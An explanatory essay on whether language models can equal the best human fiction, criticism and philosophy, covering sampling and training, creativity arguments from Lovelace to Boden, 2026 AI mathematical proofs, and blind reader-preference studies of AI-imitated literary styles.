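# Can AI match the best human fiction, criticism and philosophy, and when? The arguments, the evidence and the forecasts

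## How language models write, and what "as good as the best" could mean

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and people use them to produce short stories, whole novels, reviews and philosophy papers. People disagree about whether this writing can equal the best human work. Some think models already write as well as trained professionals. Others think models produce competent imitations, and still others think the quality of the text was never the point of literature or philosophy. They often have different ideas of what a model does, and they often mean different things by "as good as".

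### One sentence of a story

Suppose a model is partway through a story, and the text so far ends with "Before the guests came, Ruth locked the". The network receives the text as a row of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then adjusts those numbers layer by layer in light of the other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). By the last layer, the numbers for the last token carry information about Ruth, the guests and whatever came earlier. The network uses them to compute a score for every token on the fixed list, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. For simplicity, suppose only three words have any chance: "door" at 0.5, "study" at 0.3 and "piano" at 0.2.

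The software then draws one word at random according to those probabilities, so "piano" comes up one time in five. It adds the word to the text and runs the longer text through the network to calculate the probabilities for the next word. If it drew "piano", the story now has a locked piano in it, and that affects every later prediction.

A setting called temperature, written T, controls how often the model picks less likely words. The software divides each word's score by T before converting the scores to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability p to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose "door", "study" and "piano" start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their sum, 0.38, gives about 0.66 for "door", 0.24 for "study" and 0.11 for "piano". A low temperature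 therefore favours the word that was already most likely. At T = 2 the probabilities become about 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, so "piano" is chosen more often.

Raising the temperature may make a model's writing more creative over part of its range, but a high temperature also raises the probability of the tens of thousands of tokens that would be wrong in a given place. *Before and After Temperature* (Parupudi, Ponnada and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open model on 500 creative prompts at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. At 1.5 it took about 131 tokens to cover 95% of the probability, compared with about one at the lower settings. Two other language models ranked the results for creativity, under instructions to penalise incoherence. One put the 1.5 version last on 499 prompts and the other on all 500. Three human raters, all co-authors of the paper, agreed on a subset of 150. The judges had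 no such clear preference between 0.3 and 0.8.

Writing one word at a time does not rule out preparing for later words. Rhyme is the usual test case, because a poet who wants a rhyme has to steer the line towards it. Hanna and Ameisen, in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), located the internal signals that represent a rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, suppressed them and strengthened the signals for a different rhyme. In the larger models they tested, with 8 to 14 billion adjustable numbers, the second line then tended to end on the new rhyme. However, *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) describes a stress test on open models in which the rhyme never changed. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines, and in 1,540 of them it was the first word. The test could detect a plan only in signals that also produce the rhyme word, so it narrows the claim without refuting it.

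### Where the probabilities come from

The figure of 0.2 for "piano" comes from training, not from a programmer. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the billions of numbers that determine how the network transforms its input.

The first stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict each token in a very large body of mostly human text from the tokens before it. If the sentence about Ruth came from a published novel and its next word was "piano", a model that gave "piano" a probability of 0.2 would incur a penalty of about 1.61, the negative natural logarithm of 0.2. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.69. The training procedure adjusts every weight slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next token. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a model whose makers published its training data, reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage.

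Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does little else reliably. Asked to write a story about a woman who locks her piano, it may continue with a second writing assignment, since lists of assignments are common on the web. Post-training turns it into a model that answers requests. The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* (2025) points out that the objective is still next-token prediction, on a much smaller and better set of texts.

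In a further step, people rank alternative answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The language model then writes its own answers, and training shifts it towards those the reward model scores highly. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the reward model as learning from thousands of ranked comparisons without having to write anything itself. Pretraining rewarded "piano" in the story about Ruth because a novelist had written it, whereas this step rewards a whole answer because raters would probably like it. In some fields an automatic check can replace the raters, though philosophy has few such checks.

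Post-training uses far less data than pretraining but has a large effect on style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the pretraining figure. Post-training also tends to narrow the range of what a model writes, and *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) found that raising the temperature did little to restore variety in most of the models tested.

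A trained model can be steered towards a particular kind of story by prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting means putting instructions and examples into the input, such as a request for a ghost story followed by two pages of one. This changes how likely the model is to produce particular words, but leaves its weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a chosen set of texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) used both methods in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They first gave models instructions and samples and asked them to write in the manner of well-known authors, then fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works. The median cost of fine-tuning and generating text was $81 per author. Results from prompting a standard chatbot therefore do not settle what the same technology can do after further training.

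In November 2026 the leading models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That ranking is a poor guide to literary or philosophical quality, because the index behind it gives a quarter of the weight each to office-style knowledge work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The product page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the model as one for technical work and lists no test of fiction or philosophy among its benchmarks.

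### Five standards

People who argue about whether AI writing is "as good as" human writing switch between at least five standards: it passes as human, general readers prefer it, expert readers prefer it, it gets through a selective human process, or it earns lasting esteem.

Passing as human is the standard of the Turing test, in which an interrogator converses by text and tries to tell a person from a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants converse with a human and a machine at once for five minutes. GPT-4.5, prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, was judged to be the human in 73% of games. The prompt matters a good deal. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the best GPT-4 prompt in the same researchers' work succeeded only 49.7% of the time, against 66% for actual humans. In a Finnish version, reported in *Cultural Competence in Context*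 (2026), judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. These tests don't measure writing quality, since most people can pass as human without writing well.

Whether a longer AI text passes as human also depends on who is judging it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which ordinary readers spotted AI-written self-descriptions with 50 to 52% accuracy, which is about chance, while people who use models daily for their own writing recognised AI non-fiction with high accuracy. *StoryScope* (2026) used software to compare stories by features of their narrative choices. It separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.9 out of 100 on a common accuracy measure, even after editing had removed differences of style. A classifier can therefore detect an AI story that most of its readers would take to be human.

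Preferences between human and AI writing differ by audience. Chakrabarty and his co-authors ran a blind comparison, in which judges don't know who or what wrote each text. They showed the same short excerpts to college-educated general readers with no special training in writing and to expert readers with a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the professional degree in creative writing. When the AI excerpts were produced by prompting alone, general readers favoured them for writing quality, with an odds ratio of 1.82, where 1 means no preference and higher values favour AI. Expert readers strongly favoured the human excerpts, with an odds ratio of 0.13. When the models were fine-tuned, both groups favoured the AI excerpts, the experts by a smaller margin.

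A prize jury or a journal's referees apply a more demanding test, at least in principle. They read a complete work, compare it with many others and reject most of them. But standards vary by prize and journal, and luck affects borderline decisions. Acceptance also shows only that a piece met the standard, which a journal's ordinary papers meet as well as its best ones.

Lasting esteem means that a work is still ranked among the best in its field after its first readers have died. No model-written work can have met this standard yet, because GPT-3, the first widely recognised large language model, dates from 2020. A faster experiment could not replace waiting. Under one definition from the literature on creativity, a work is original if it is the first to show a distinctive attribute that other works then adopt, so a jury reading a new manuscript cannot know whether it is original in this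 sense.

A work can meet a more demanding one of the five standards without meeting the less demanding ones. *Finnegans Wake*, for example, has lasting esteem but would probably lose to a competent thriller in a blind comparison among general readers.

### The average professional and the best

Suppose a perfectly fair panel scored the work of a thousand professional novelists, and the scores followed a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. A model that always scored 65 would beat about 69% of these writers, and a study comparing it with novelists picked at random would report a clear win. But the best of the thousand would score about 92. Even a model that scored 80, and so won roughly 98% of comparisons, would be twelve points short. Once a model beats nearly everyone in the sample, further wins are almost no help in measuring how far it is from the best writers,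 because a random sample rarely includes any of them.

A similar pattern appeared in a test of word association. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on a task that asks for ten words as different in meaning from one another as possible. Several models released up to June 2025 beat the human average, but none reached the average of the top half of the people, let alone the top tenth. Listing unrelated words is very different from writing a novel, and those models are now old, but the same data would support "AI beats humans" or "humans beat AI" depending on which humans one picks.

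A study has to recruit top writers to show how AI compares with them. *Pron vs Prompt* (Marco, Gonzalo and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 against the prize-winning Argentine novelist Patricio Pron. Each wrote synopses of about 600 words for the same 60 invented film titles, and critics and literary scholars scored them from 0 to 3. Pron's mean score for creativity was 1.94, roughly double GPT-4's. GPT-4 is now several generations out of date, and one novelist is a small sample of the best writers. Choosing an opponent of Pron's standing was the more useful part of the experiment, but few later ones have done the same.

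### One success and many

Both camps could cite another result from the same contest. Experts gave GPT-4's texts the highest possible mark for creativity eleven times, but no text got it from more than one expert. Three experts read each of its 120 synopses (60 in Spanish, 60 in English), so they gave the top mark in about 3% of readings.

Suppose a model writes one excellent story in every fifty. Someone who generates 200 stories has a 98% chance of getting at least one excellent one, and can publish it as proof of what AI can do. But the chance that the model's next five stories are all excellent is about three in a billion. Human writers discard drafts too, so selection doesn't discredit the result, but it matters who selects. If a person with good taste had to read all 200 stories, part of the achievement belongs to that person. A model that could pick out its own best story would have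 shown more ability.

Even on easy questions, the newest models still show a gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions simple enough for most people, in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. But when passing a group required answering all four variants correctly on four tries each, those models passed an average of 85.8% of groups. If errors of about 3% had struck at random, they would have passed only about 61%, so the failures must cluster on particular questions. Fiction has no answer key, but a novel's length creates a similar difficulty. If each of a hundred scenes independently had a 97% chance of succeeding, the book would have about a 5% chance of containing no failed scenes. The comparison is limited, partly because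 great novels survive some bad scenes.

### Fiction, criticism and philosophy

The standard for success also differs by kind of writing. A story has no correct version, and it can succeed with invented facts and an absurd premise. The critics in the Pron contest scored attractiveness, originality, whether the author had a recognisable voice, and whether they would put the piece in an anthology, all of which depend on a reader's response.

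Criticism has to be true to the work it discusses. A critic who misquotes the poem or misremembers the plot has failed at a basic level, but accuracy alone produces only a summary. Good criticism also makes a judgement and points out features of the work that readers missed but can find when they go back to it. This takes taste, which is harder to score than accuracy.

Some parts of a philosophical argument can be judged more strictly, because other philosophers can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the paper represents its opponents fairly and whether someone has already published the idea. They usually cannot settle whether the conclusion is true, and a referee may recommend a paper while thinking it wrong. Polished prose can also mislead more in philosophy than in fiction. A philosopher who reads a good argument will want to know how its author would answer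 the next objection, whereas someone who enjoys a short story may not care how its author would have handled a different ending. Millière and Buckner apply to language models a distinction from cognitive science between performance and competence. Doing well on a task is evidence of the underlying ability, but later findings can overturn that evidence, for instance if the system fails when the task changes slightly.

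## Whether prediction rules out creativity

A language model learns to predict human writing, then writes by predicting. Many people conclude that it cannot be creative, however much readers admire the results. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A language model draws its text from patterns that training fitted to existing text.
2. Text drawn in this way only recombines what already exists.
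3. Creativity requires more than recombination.
4. So language models are not creative.

If the premises are true, no blind comparison could overturn the conclusion, because a story that impressed every reader would still be a recombination.

### From the Analytical Engine to the stochastic parrot

The argument's earliest forerunner appears in the mathematician Ada Lovelace's notes, published in 1843, on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. Lovelace wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She accepted that the engine could produce unexpected results. Someone could invent an arbitrary law for a series and use the engine to get numbers nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she considered this little more than a philosophical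 amusement. But she held that the method always came from a person, and that the engine could follow an analysis but had no power of "anticipating any analytical relations or truths".

Turing (1950) answered Lovelace in the paper that introduced the Turing test. He thought she had judged correctly from the evidence available to her, but that it did not settle what such a machine could do. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, it could have imitated any other digital machine, including one that learned for itself.

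Turing then considered a broader objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He asked who could be certain that their own original work was not "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching". A third version held that machines never take us by surprise, and he replied that they often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. That reply is fairly weak, since a person's miscalculation doesn't show that the machine is creative. His explanation of why people make the objection is better. They assume that once they know a fact they know everything that follows from it, so they see no merit in working out the consequences. Mathematicians can take centuries to find a proof, even though every theorem follows from axioms they already accept.

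The modern objection starts from a language model's training text, since nobody tells the model what to write word by word. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using information about how the forms combine but "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means involving chance. Bender's essay *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026) presents the phrase as one of several attempts to describe vividly what models do when people use them to produce text, and adds another, "synthetic text extruding machine".

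The description makes two claims. The first, "stitching together", is close to premise 2. The second, "without any reference to meaning", is about understanding and intention, and it could be true of an entirely new text. Whether literature needs an author who means something is a separate dispute.

### Three kinds of creativity

Premise 3 depends on what creativity is. Researchers who study it in language models often start from the work of Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) quotes her definition of creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising and valuable". Novelty alone is not enough under this definition, because a random string of letters is almost certainly new but has no value.

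Boden also distinguishes psychological creativity, which is having an idea that is new to the person who thinks of it, from having an idea that is new in history. A child who compares snow to a blanket without having heard the comparison is creative only in the psychological sense. The two kinds overlap more for a language model, because its training text covers so much of the written record. An idea absent from that text is, roughly speaking, new to the model, and it has a fair chance of being new to everyone.

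She then describes three ways of arriving at new ideas. The first, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas that people had not connected, or had connected only indirectly. In "A Valediction: Forbidding Mourning", John Donne compares two parted lovers to the legs of a pair of compasses. His readers already knew about love and compasses, and the poem's achievement is to connect them.

Exploratory creativity means working within a style to find out what its rules allow. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) quotes Boden as saying that, in the most interesting cases, the explorer discovers "both the potential and the limits" of the style. For example, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* keeps the detective story's clues, suspects and brilliant detective, but makes the narrator the murderer.

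Transformational creativity changes a style by altering or dropping one of its defining rules. Walt Whitman's *Leaves of Grass* largely dropped regular metre and rhyme, which most readers of English in 1855 thought a poem had to have.

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Whitman's long parallel lines owe much to the King James Bible, so he changed the rules of English verse partly by combining it with a book his readers already knew. Some of Christie's readers thought she had cheated, which would put her novel closer to the third kind.

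On Boden's account, premise 3 is false as stated, because combining ideas is one way of being creative. A sceptic can still make the narrower claim that recombination never produces the third kind of creativity, transformation. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) takes roughly this position. It argues that models rely on the distributions they learn from, so they might at most achieve the first two kinds, and that the training methods of the time could not produce the third. Its argument is about training by imitation. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025), which studies the creative limits of next-token prediction, covers combination and exploration but not transformation.

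### Texts that nobody has written

Even a very crude model produces sentences that are not in its training text. Suppose a model predicts each word from the previous word alone and is trained on two sentences, "Ruth locked the piano" and "Omar tuned the violin". It starts with "Ruth" half the time and "Omar" the other half. After "the", it picks "piano" or "violin" with equal probability, because each follows "the" once in the training text. The model therefore writes four sentences equally often, and two of them, "Ruth locked the violin" and "Omar tuned the piano", are new.

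A neural network can go further because training gives words with similar uses similar lists of numbers. It can give a reasonable probability to "Omar tuned the cello" even if its training text never mentions anyone tuning a cello, because the words "cello" and "violin" appear in similar contexts. With three plausible words at each step, there are about 5 × 10^47 possible 100-word passages. Olmo 3's pretraining text had about 6 × 10^12 tokens, so it could contain only a tiny fraction of them.

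Millière and Buckner contrast language models with "Blockhead", a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Blockhead holds an intelligent conversation by looking up a stored reply to every possible exchange. Language models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity for this is limited, and researchers have found outputs that appear nowhere in the training data.

New sentences are easy to produce, however. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* gives the example of a simple grammar that combines a subject, a verb and an object, as in "the cat chased a rat". It can produce sentences nobody has written, but this takes no leap of thought because each word only has to fit the words around it. Writing is harder when it has to meet a condition that depends on the whole text. In a detective story, for example, the solution has to make sense of clues planted two hundred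 pages earlier.

Premise 2 seems obvious partly because "recombine" can mean two things. If it means rearranging existing words, premise 2 is true of nearly everything a model writes. But *Middlemarch* also rearranges existing words, so premise 3 would make George Eliot uncreative. If "recombine" means rearranging existing ideas, premise 3 is more plausible. But the way a model samples words does not show that its ideas must be old, since people have expressed nearly every new idea in old words.

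Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the redescription fallacy. The mistake is to reason that because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, that is all the model does. Natural selection produced eyes because they helped animals leave more offspring, but that is a poor description of how an eye works. To find out what a trained network does, researchers have to study the network as well as the goal that shaped it.

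### Training that stops imitating

Premise 1 describes a model fairly well straight after pretraining, but less well after training on rewards. This training scores the model's own attempts, so it needs no human text for the model to match. In mathematics the score can be a checkable reward, which comes from an automatic test of correctness. One such test uses Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof.

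A common version of this training also penalises the model for drifting too far from where it started. Suppose the starting model writes text x with probability p(x), the text earns reward r(x), and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best new probability is proportional to p(x) × exp(r(x)/β). If one attempt in a thousand solves a problem, successes earn 1, failures earn 0 and β is 0.1, the odds of success are multiplied by exp(10), or about 22,000. The share of successful attempts rises from 0.1% to about 96%, so the trained model usually solves a problem that the patterns in human text led it to solve only once in a thousand tries.

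A sceptic can point out that the formula only multiplies probabilities that were already there. An approach that began with a chance of one in a trillion would still come up only about twice in a hundred million attempts after training, and in practice the model would never have produced a success to reward. This limit is real, but it can shift as the model learns. A model that has learned to solve easier problems has a better chance on harder ones, so an approach that was once hopelessly unlikely may become likely enough to appear in training.

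Turing foresaw the method when he proposed building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it partly by punishments and rewards. He also noted that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the pupil cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments. Modern models get around this limit by first learning from trillions of tokens of text.

In fiction, the rewards usually depend on raters' preferences. Training on them also moves a model away from copying human text, but this does not guarantee originality, because it pushes the model towards whatever pleases the raters, which may be a familiar kind of story. Researchers have measured a good deal of similarity in what models write.

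### How much human work recombines

Turing's remark about the seed planted by teaching raises a problem for premise 3, since human writers recombine existing material all the time. Shakespeare took most of the plot of *Romeo and Juliet* from a poem by Arthur Brooke, who had taken it from earlier versions. Folk tales borrow even more, as motifs such as the three wishes or the cruel stepmother pass from teller to teller until no one person is the author.

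In *Latent spaces of culture*, Underwood (2021) used this kind of case to answer the parrots paper. Historians regularly find meaning in genres, nursery rhymes and folktale motifs that never had a single author with a clear purpose. He wrote that stitching together forms observed elsewhere is "often what we do too".

This reply removes an objection in principle, but it does little to show that models write well. A dull pastiche of Shakespeare is also a recombination, and people and models could both recombine without doing it equally well. People can also draw on things other than text. Donne could have held a pair of compasses, whereas a language model knows them mainly through what people have written about them. Someone might argue that creativity requires this contact with the world. That would be an objection to what the model learned from rather than to prediction, and a system that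 learned by prediction from a richer source could escape it.

### The mathematics of 2026

Open mathematical problems are a good test of novelty because nobody has written down a solution that a model could have memorised, and specialists have often spent decades on the obvious approaches. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that the disproof was innovative because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. This looks like Boden's first kind of creativity. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes a comment calling the disproof evidence that AI can have "original ingenious" ideas. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Fortune (2026) places it in a run of results that began in mid-2025, when models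 solved five of six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had reached the Jacobian conjecture by July 2026.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with more than 370 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns networks of points, each of which needs a colour from a fixed list. Each link between two points has a rule by which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find one by choosing a colour for one point, following the links to colour the rest, and trying another colour if that leads to a contradiction. The conjecture is that the problem becomes hard when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. If the list of colours is long enough, then even when some colouring obeys 99% of the rules, finding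 one that obeys just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in a large class for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Proofs in this area often use an error-correcting code to replace each colour with a long string of bits. A test that reads only a few of the bits can then detect most bad colourings. The choice of code matters a lot, and specialists had worked with several, including the "long code" and the "short code". Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, read OpenAI's paper on the night of its release. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her text messages. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which is neither the long code nor the short code and has a "crazy recursive construction". She still suspected that a proof using a more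 natural code might exist.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) recounts that the rumour of an AI proof reached Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 11 September. Minzer and two doctoral students had already proved a weaker related result, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, and they put 95 pages online three days later. Their proof also used a new error-correcting code, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). Leading specialists were therefore already inventing codes. On that view, OpenAI's model was exploring the field's style at a very high level. Someone who thinks the familiar codes defined the style could say that the model changed the rules.

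The argument from prediction fails whether or not the new code is only a recombination of existing ideas. If it is, then recombination can produce what a specialist calls completely new, and premise 3 is false. If it is more than that, premise 2 is false. A sceptic could say that the code does not count as creative because the system did not mean anything by it, but that objection depends on intention rather than on how the text was produced.

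Some of the results also meet Boden's requirement of surprise. In 2007 Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer with access to the right source of yes-or-no answers could efficiently carry out any quantum operation. OpenAI's release included a proof that it could, though most experts had expected the opposite. Later in October Anthropic and OpenAI both posted disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), a standard assumption about how slowly any algorithm must solve certain logic problems. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

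In November Anthropic's models proved a stronger, generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026) announced the proof in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, but many readers missed the irony in the title and took it as an insult to the models. Lovelace thought the Analytical Engine could not anticipate mathematical truths, and in this respect Anthropic's models far surpass the machine she described.

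The results refute the claim that a system built on next-token prediction cannot produce ideas that are new to history, surprising to experts and valuable to them. They do not show that prediction alone is enough, because a system that solves such problems may also depend on reward-based training, long searches and automatic checks. But today's chatbots are also trained extensively after pretraining, so an argument about pure prediction does not apply to them either.

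The papers were less impressive as writing. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and many citations were irrelevant. She asked OpenAI's Astra model for a clear statement of what one key component achieved, and it assembled one from claims scattered across the paper. Another manuscript in the release described a three-dimensional tile that fills space without ever repeating periodically. The mathematician Chaim Goodman-Strauss saw novel ideas in it but told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it was "unnecessarily difficult to read". A system can evidently have an original idea and explain it badly, as many mathematicians do, but this would be a more serious weakness in a novelist.

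### Fields without a proof checker

A proof checker such as Lean separates correct proofs from ones that only look correct. When OpenAI released its papers in October, it at first offered Lean versions of about 42% of them, and within days it withdrew three papers in algebraic geometry because of a misplaced minus sign. Aaronson wrote that, as of 20 November, several AI results without Lean certificates had been retracted, but none with them. Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, complained that he could not point to a specific flaw in several papers in his area because they were too vague to amount to proofs, a problem also familiar in philosophy.

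The mathematicians had also supplied the questions. Khot stated the Unique Games Conjecture precisely enough that anyone could tell what would count as a proof, and Aaronson observed that the upheaval affected everyone who cared about "crisply-stated problems". A novelist starts without such a statement, and much of the work is deciding what the book should be about. A philosopher may become famous for asking a question rather than answering one.

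Some philosophical questions resemble mathematical ones. Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, lists several, including whether an argument is valid, whether a principle is compatible with a particular judgement and what a belief implies. Weinberg, who edits the philosophy news site Daily Nous, adds that most of the solutions philosophers offer depend on accepting certain premises. He thinks future AI systems will probably be good at reasoning from premises to conclusions. The mathematical results make this more plausible, though they are little help in deciding which premises to accept.

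Less in fiction can be checked. A model could have produced unmetred, unrhymed lines like those Whitman published in 1855 simply by making mistakes. His achievement depended on seeing which departures from the rules were worth keeping, and many of his first reviewers did not recognise them. Rewarding a model according to those reviewers' judgments would probably have trained it back towards rhyme.

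### The sceptical view after the proofs

A sceptic who accepts all the mathematics can still make the narrower claim, described by Millière and Buckner, that models succeed at interpolation but fail at extrapolation. On this view, models can handle cases similar to those in their training data, but not cases with few or no similar examples there. The main evidence is that small changes to a task's wording or structure can make a model's performance collapse, which suggests that the model relied on the task being familiar.

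Given the mathematical results, the sceptic can add a second step. Checkable rewards can take a model beyond what human text supports, because a checker accepts a strange approach as readily as a conventional one. Human raters are less reliable when the work is unfamiliar, since they judge partly by what they already like. On this view, models should become original in mathematics and programming but remain derivative in fiction, criticism and the less formal parts of philosophy. In this argument, unlike the original one, the obstacle comes from the available training signals, so a better signal could remove it.

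This view is hard to test without a measure of similarity. Any successful output will resemble something in the training data in some respect, so a sceptic can always call it interpolation afterwards. If the new code in the Unique Games proof counts as interpolation, interpolation covers most of what people admire in human research. To make the claim testable, sceptics have to specify in advance which tasks lie outside the training data. Some experiments do this on a small scale. Millière and Buckner cite models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, a pattern absent from their training data. Making verbs agree is far from inventing a literary form, but the result is evidence against the claim that models are strictly limited to familiar cases.

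Another reply is that problem-solving abilities may transfer to fiction and philosophy. Solving a hard problem involves noticing that an approach has failed, keeping a long-term goal in view and seeing similarities between distant subjects, and these abilities are also useful to novelists and philosophers. How much they transfer has to be tested. The Unique Games paper gives some reason for caution, because the model that wrote it was very capable at mathematics but produced a paper that an expert could hardly read. However, OpenAI released the paper as a proof, so it is weak evidence about what a model could write if its training had rewarded clear prose, and even weaker evidence about a model trained to write stories.

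## What readers prefer when authorship is hidden

Hiding who wrote a text removes one source of bias, because readers cannot rate it higher or lower for having come from a machine. This bias may be smaller than people assume, since *Know Your Author* (2026) found that authorship labels made no reliable difference to ratings of short stories. Several blind tests have found that readers like AI prose as much as human prose or more. Whether these results show that AI now writes as well as the best authors, as some people conclude, depends on what the readers saw and which writers the models were compared with.

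### Fifty styles and 28 trained writers

The most detailed evidence comes from the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, last updated in November 2026. They wanted to know whether AI imitations of an author could compete with the author's own books, which matters in copyright cases. Every text in the experiment therefore imitates a known writer. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses in advance.

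Five doctoral students in English literature helped choose 50 authors, including Alice Munro, Kazuo Ishiguro, Marilynne Robinson and Haruki Murakami. For each author, the team took one published passage and wrote a detailed description of its events. In the description for Ottessa Moshfegh's *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, for example, the narrator loses her friend Reva in the September 11 attacks and keeps watching footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. The task was to write that scene in Moshfegh's style.

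The human competitors were 28 writers, nearly all of them students or graduates of MFA programmes such as the Iowa Writers' Workshop. They chose whom to imitate and received the description, 20 sample passages and notes on the author's style. They had no deadline and earned $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts in total. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and each wrote one excerpt per author.

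For the fine-tuning stage, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described the events of each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the passages. They excluded the passage used in the contest from the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one excerpt, which competed against all three human versions.

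The researchers regenerated a fine-tuned model's excerpt if it copied the author's wording or left out required content. They also used the ordinary GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical slips, whereas the human writers had to edit their own work.

The 28 writers also served as the expert readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college-educated people from Britain and the United States. To judge writing quality, readers chose the better of two excerpts. To judge fidelity to the author's style, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it.

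### From odds ratios to percentages

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If readers choose the AI excerpt three times out of four, the odds of choosing AI are 3 to 1 and the odds of choosing the human text are 1 to 3, so the odds ratio is 3 divided by 1/3, or 9. The square root of the odds ratio therefore gives the odds of choosing AI. After fine-tuning, the expert readers' odds ratio for stylistic fidelity was 8.16. Its square root is about 2.86, and odds of 2.86 to 1 mean that experts chose AI about 74% of the time. Treating 8.16 as plain odds would give 89%.

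*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper on the same experiment, gives percentages directly but counts differently, by which text won the majority vote of the three experts who judged each pair. For general readers, it uses a smaller group of 131 people, with five judging each pair. The table shows both sets of results.

| Readers and question | Method | Odds ratio for AI | Share of single choices for AI (calculated) | Share of pairs AI won by majority vote |
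|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, quality | Prompting | 0.13 | 27% | 17% |
| Experts, style | Prompting | 0.16 | 29% | 28% |
| General readers, quality | Prompting | 1.82 | 57% | 56% |
| General readers, style | Prompting | 1.06 | 51% | 47% |
| Experts, quality | Fine-tuning | 1.87 | 58% | 62% |
| Experts, style | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% | 81% |
| General readers, quality | Fine-tuning | 5.42 | 70% | 69% |
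| General readers, style | Fine-tuning | 16.65 | 80% | 80% |

The best-known figure from the companion paper is that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI writing in 82.7% of cases. That figure counts majority votes, which tend to enlarge a lead. The odds ratio implies that the human text received closer to 73% of the experts' individual choices. If each of three judges independently had a 73% chance of choosing the human text, it would win the majority vote about 82% of the time.

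The experts' preference for the fine-tuned AI was much clearer on style than on quality. The quality result also comes from only 30 AI excerpts, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have changed it noticeably.

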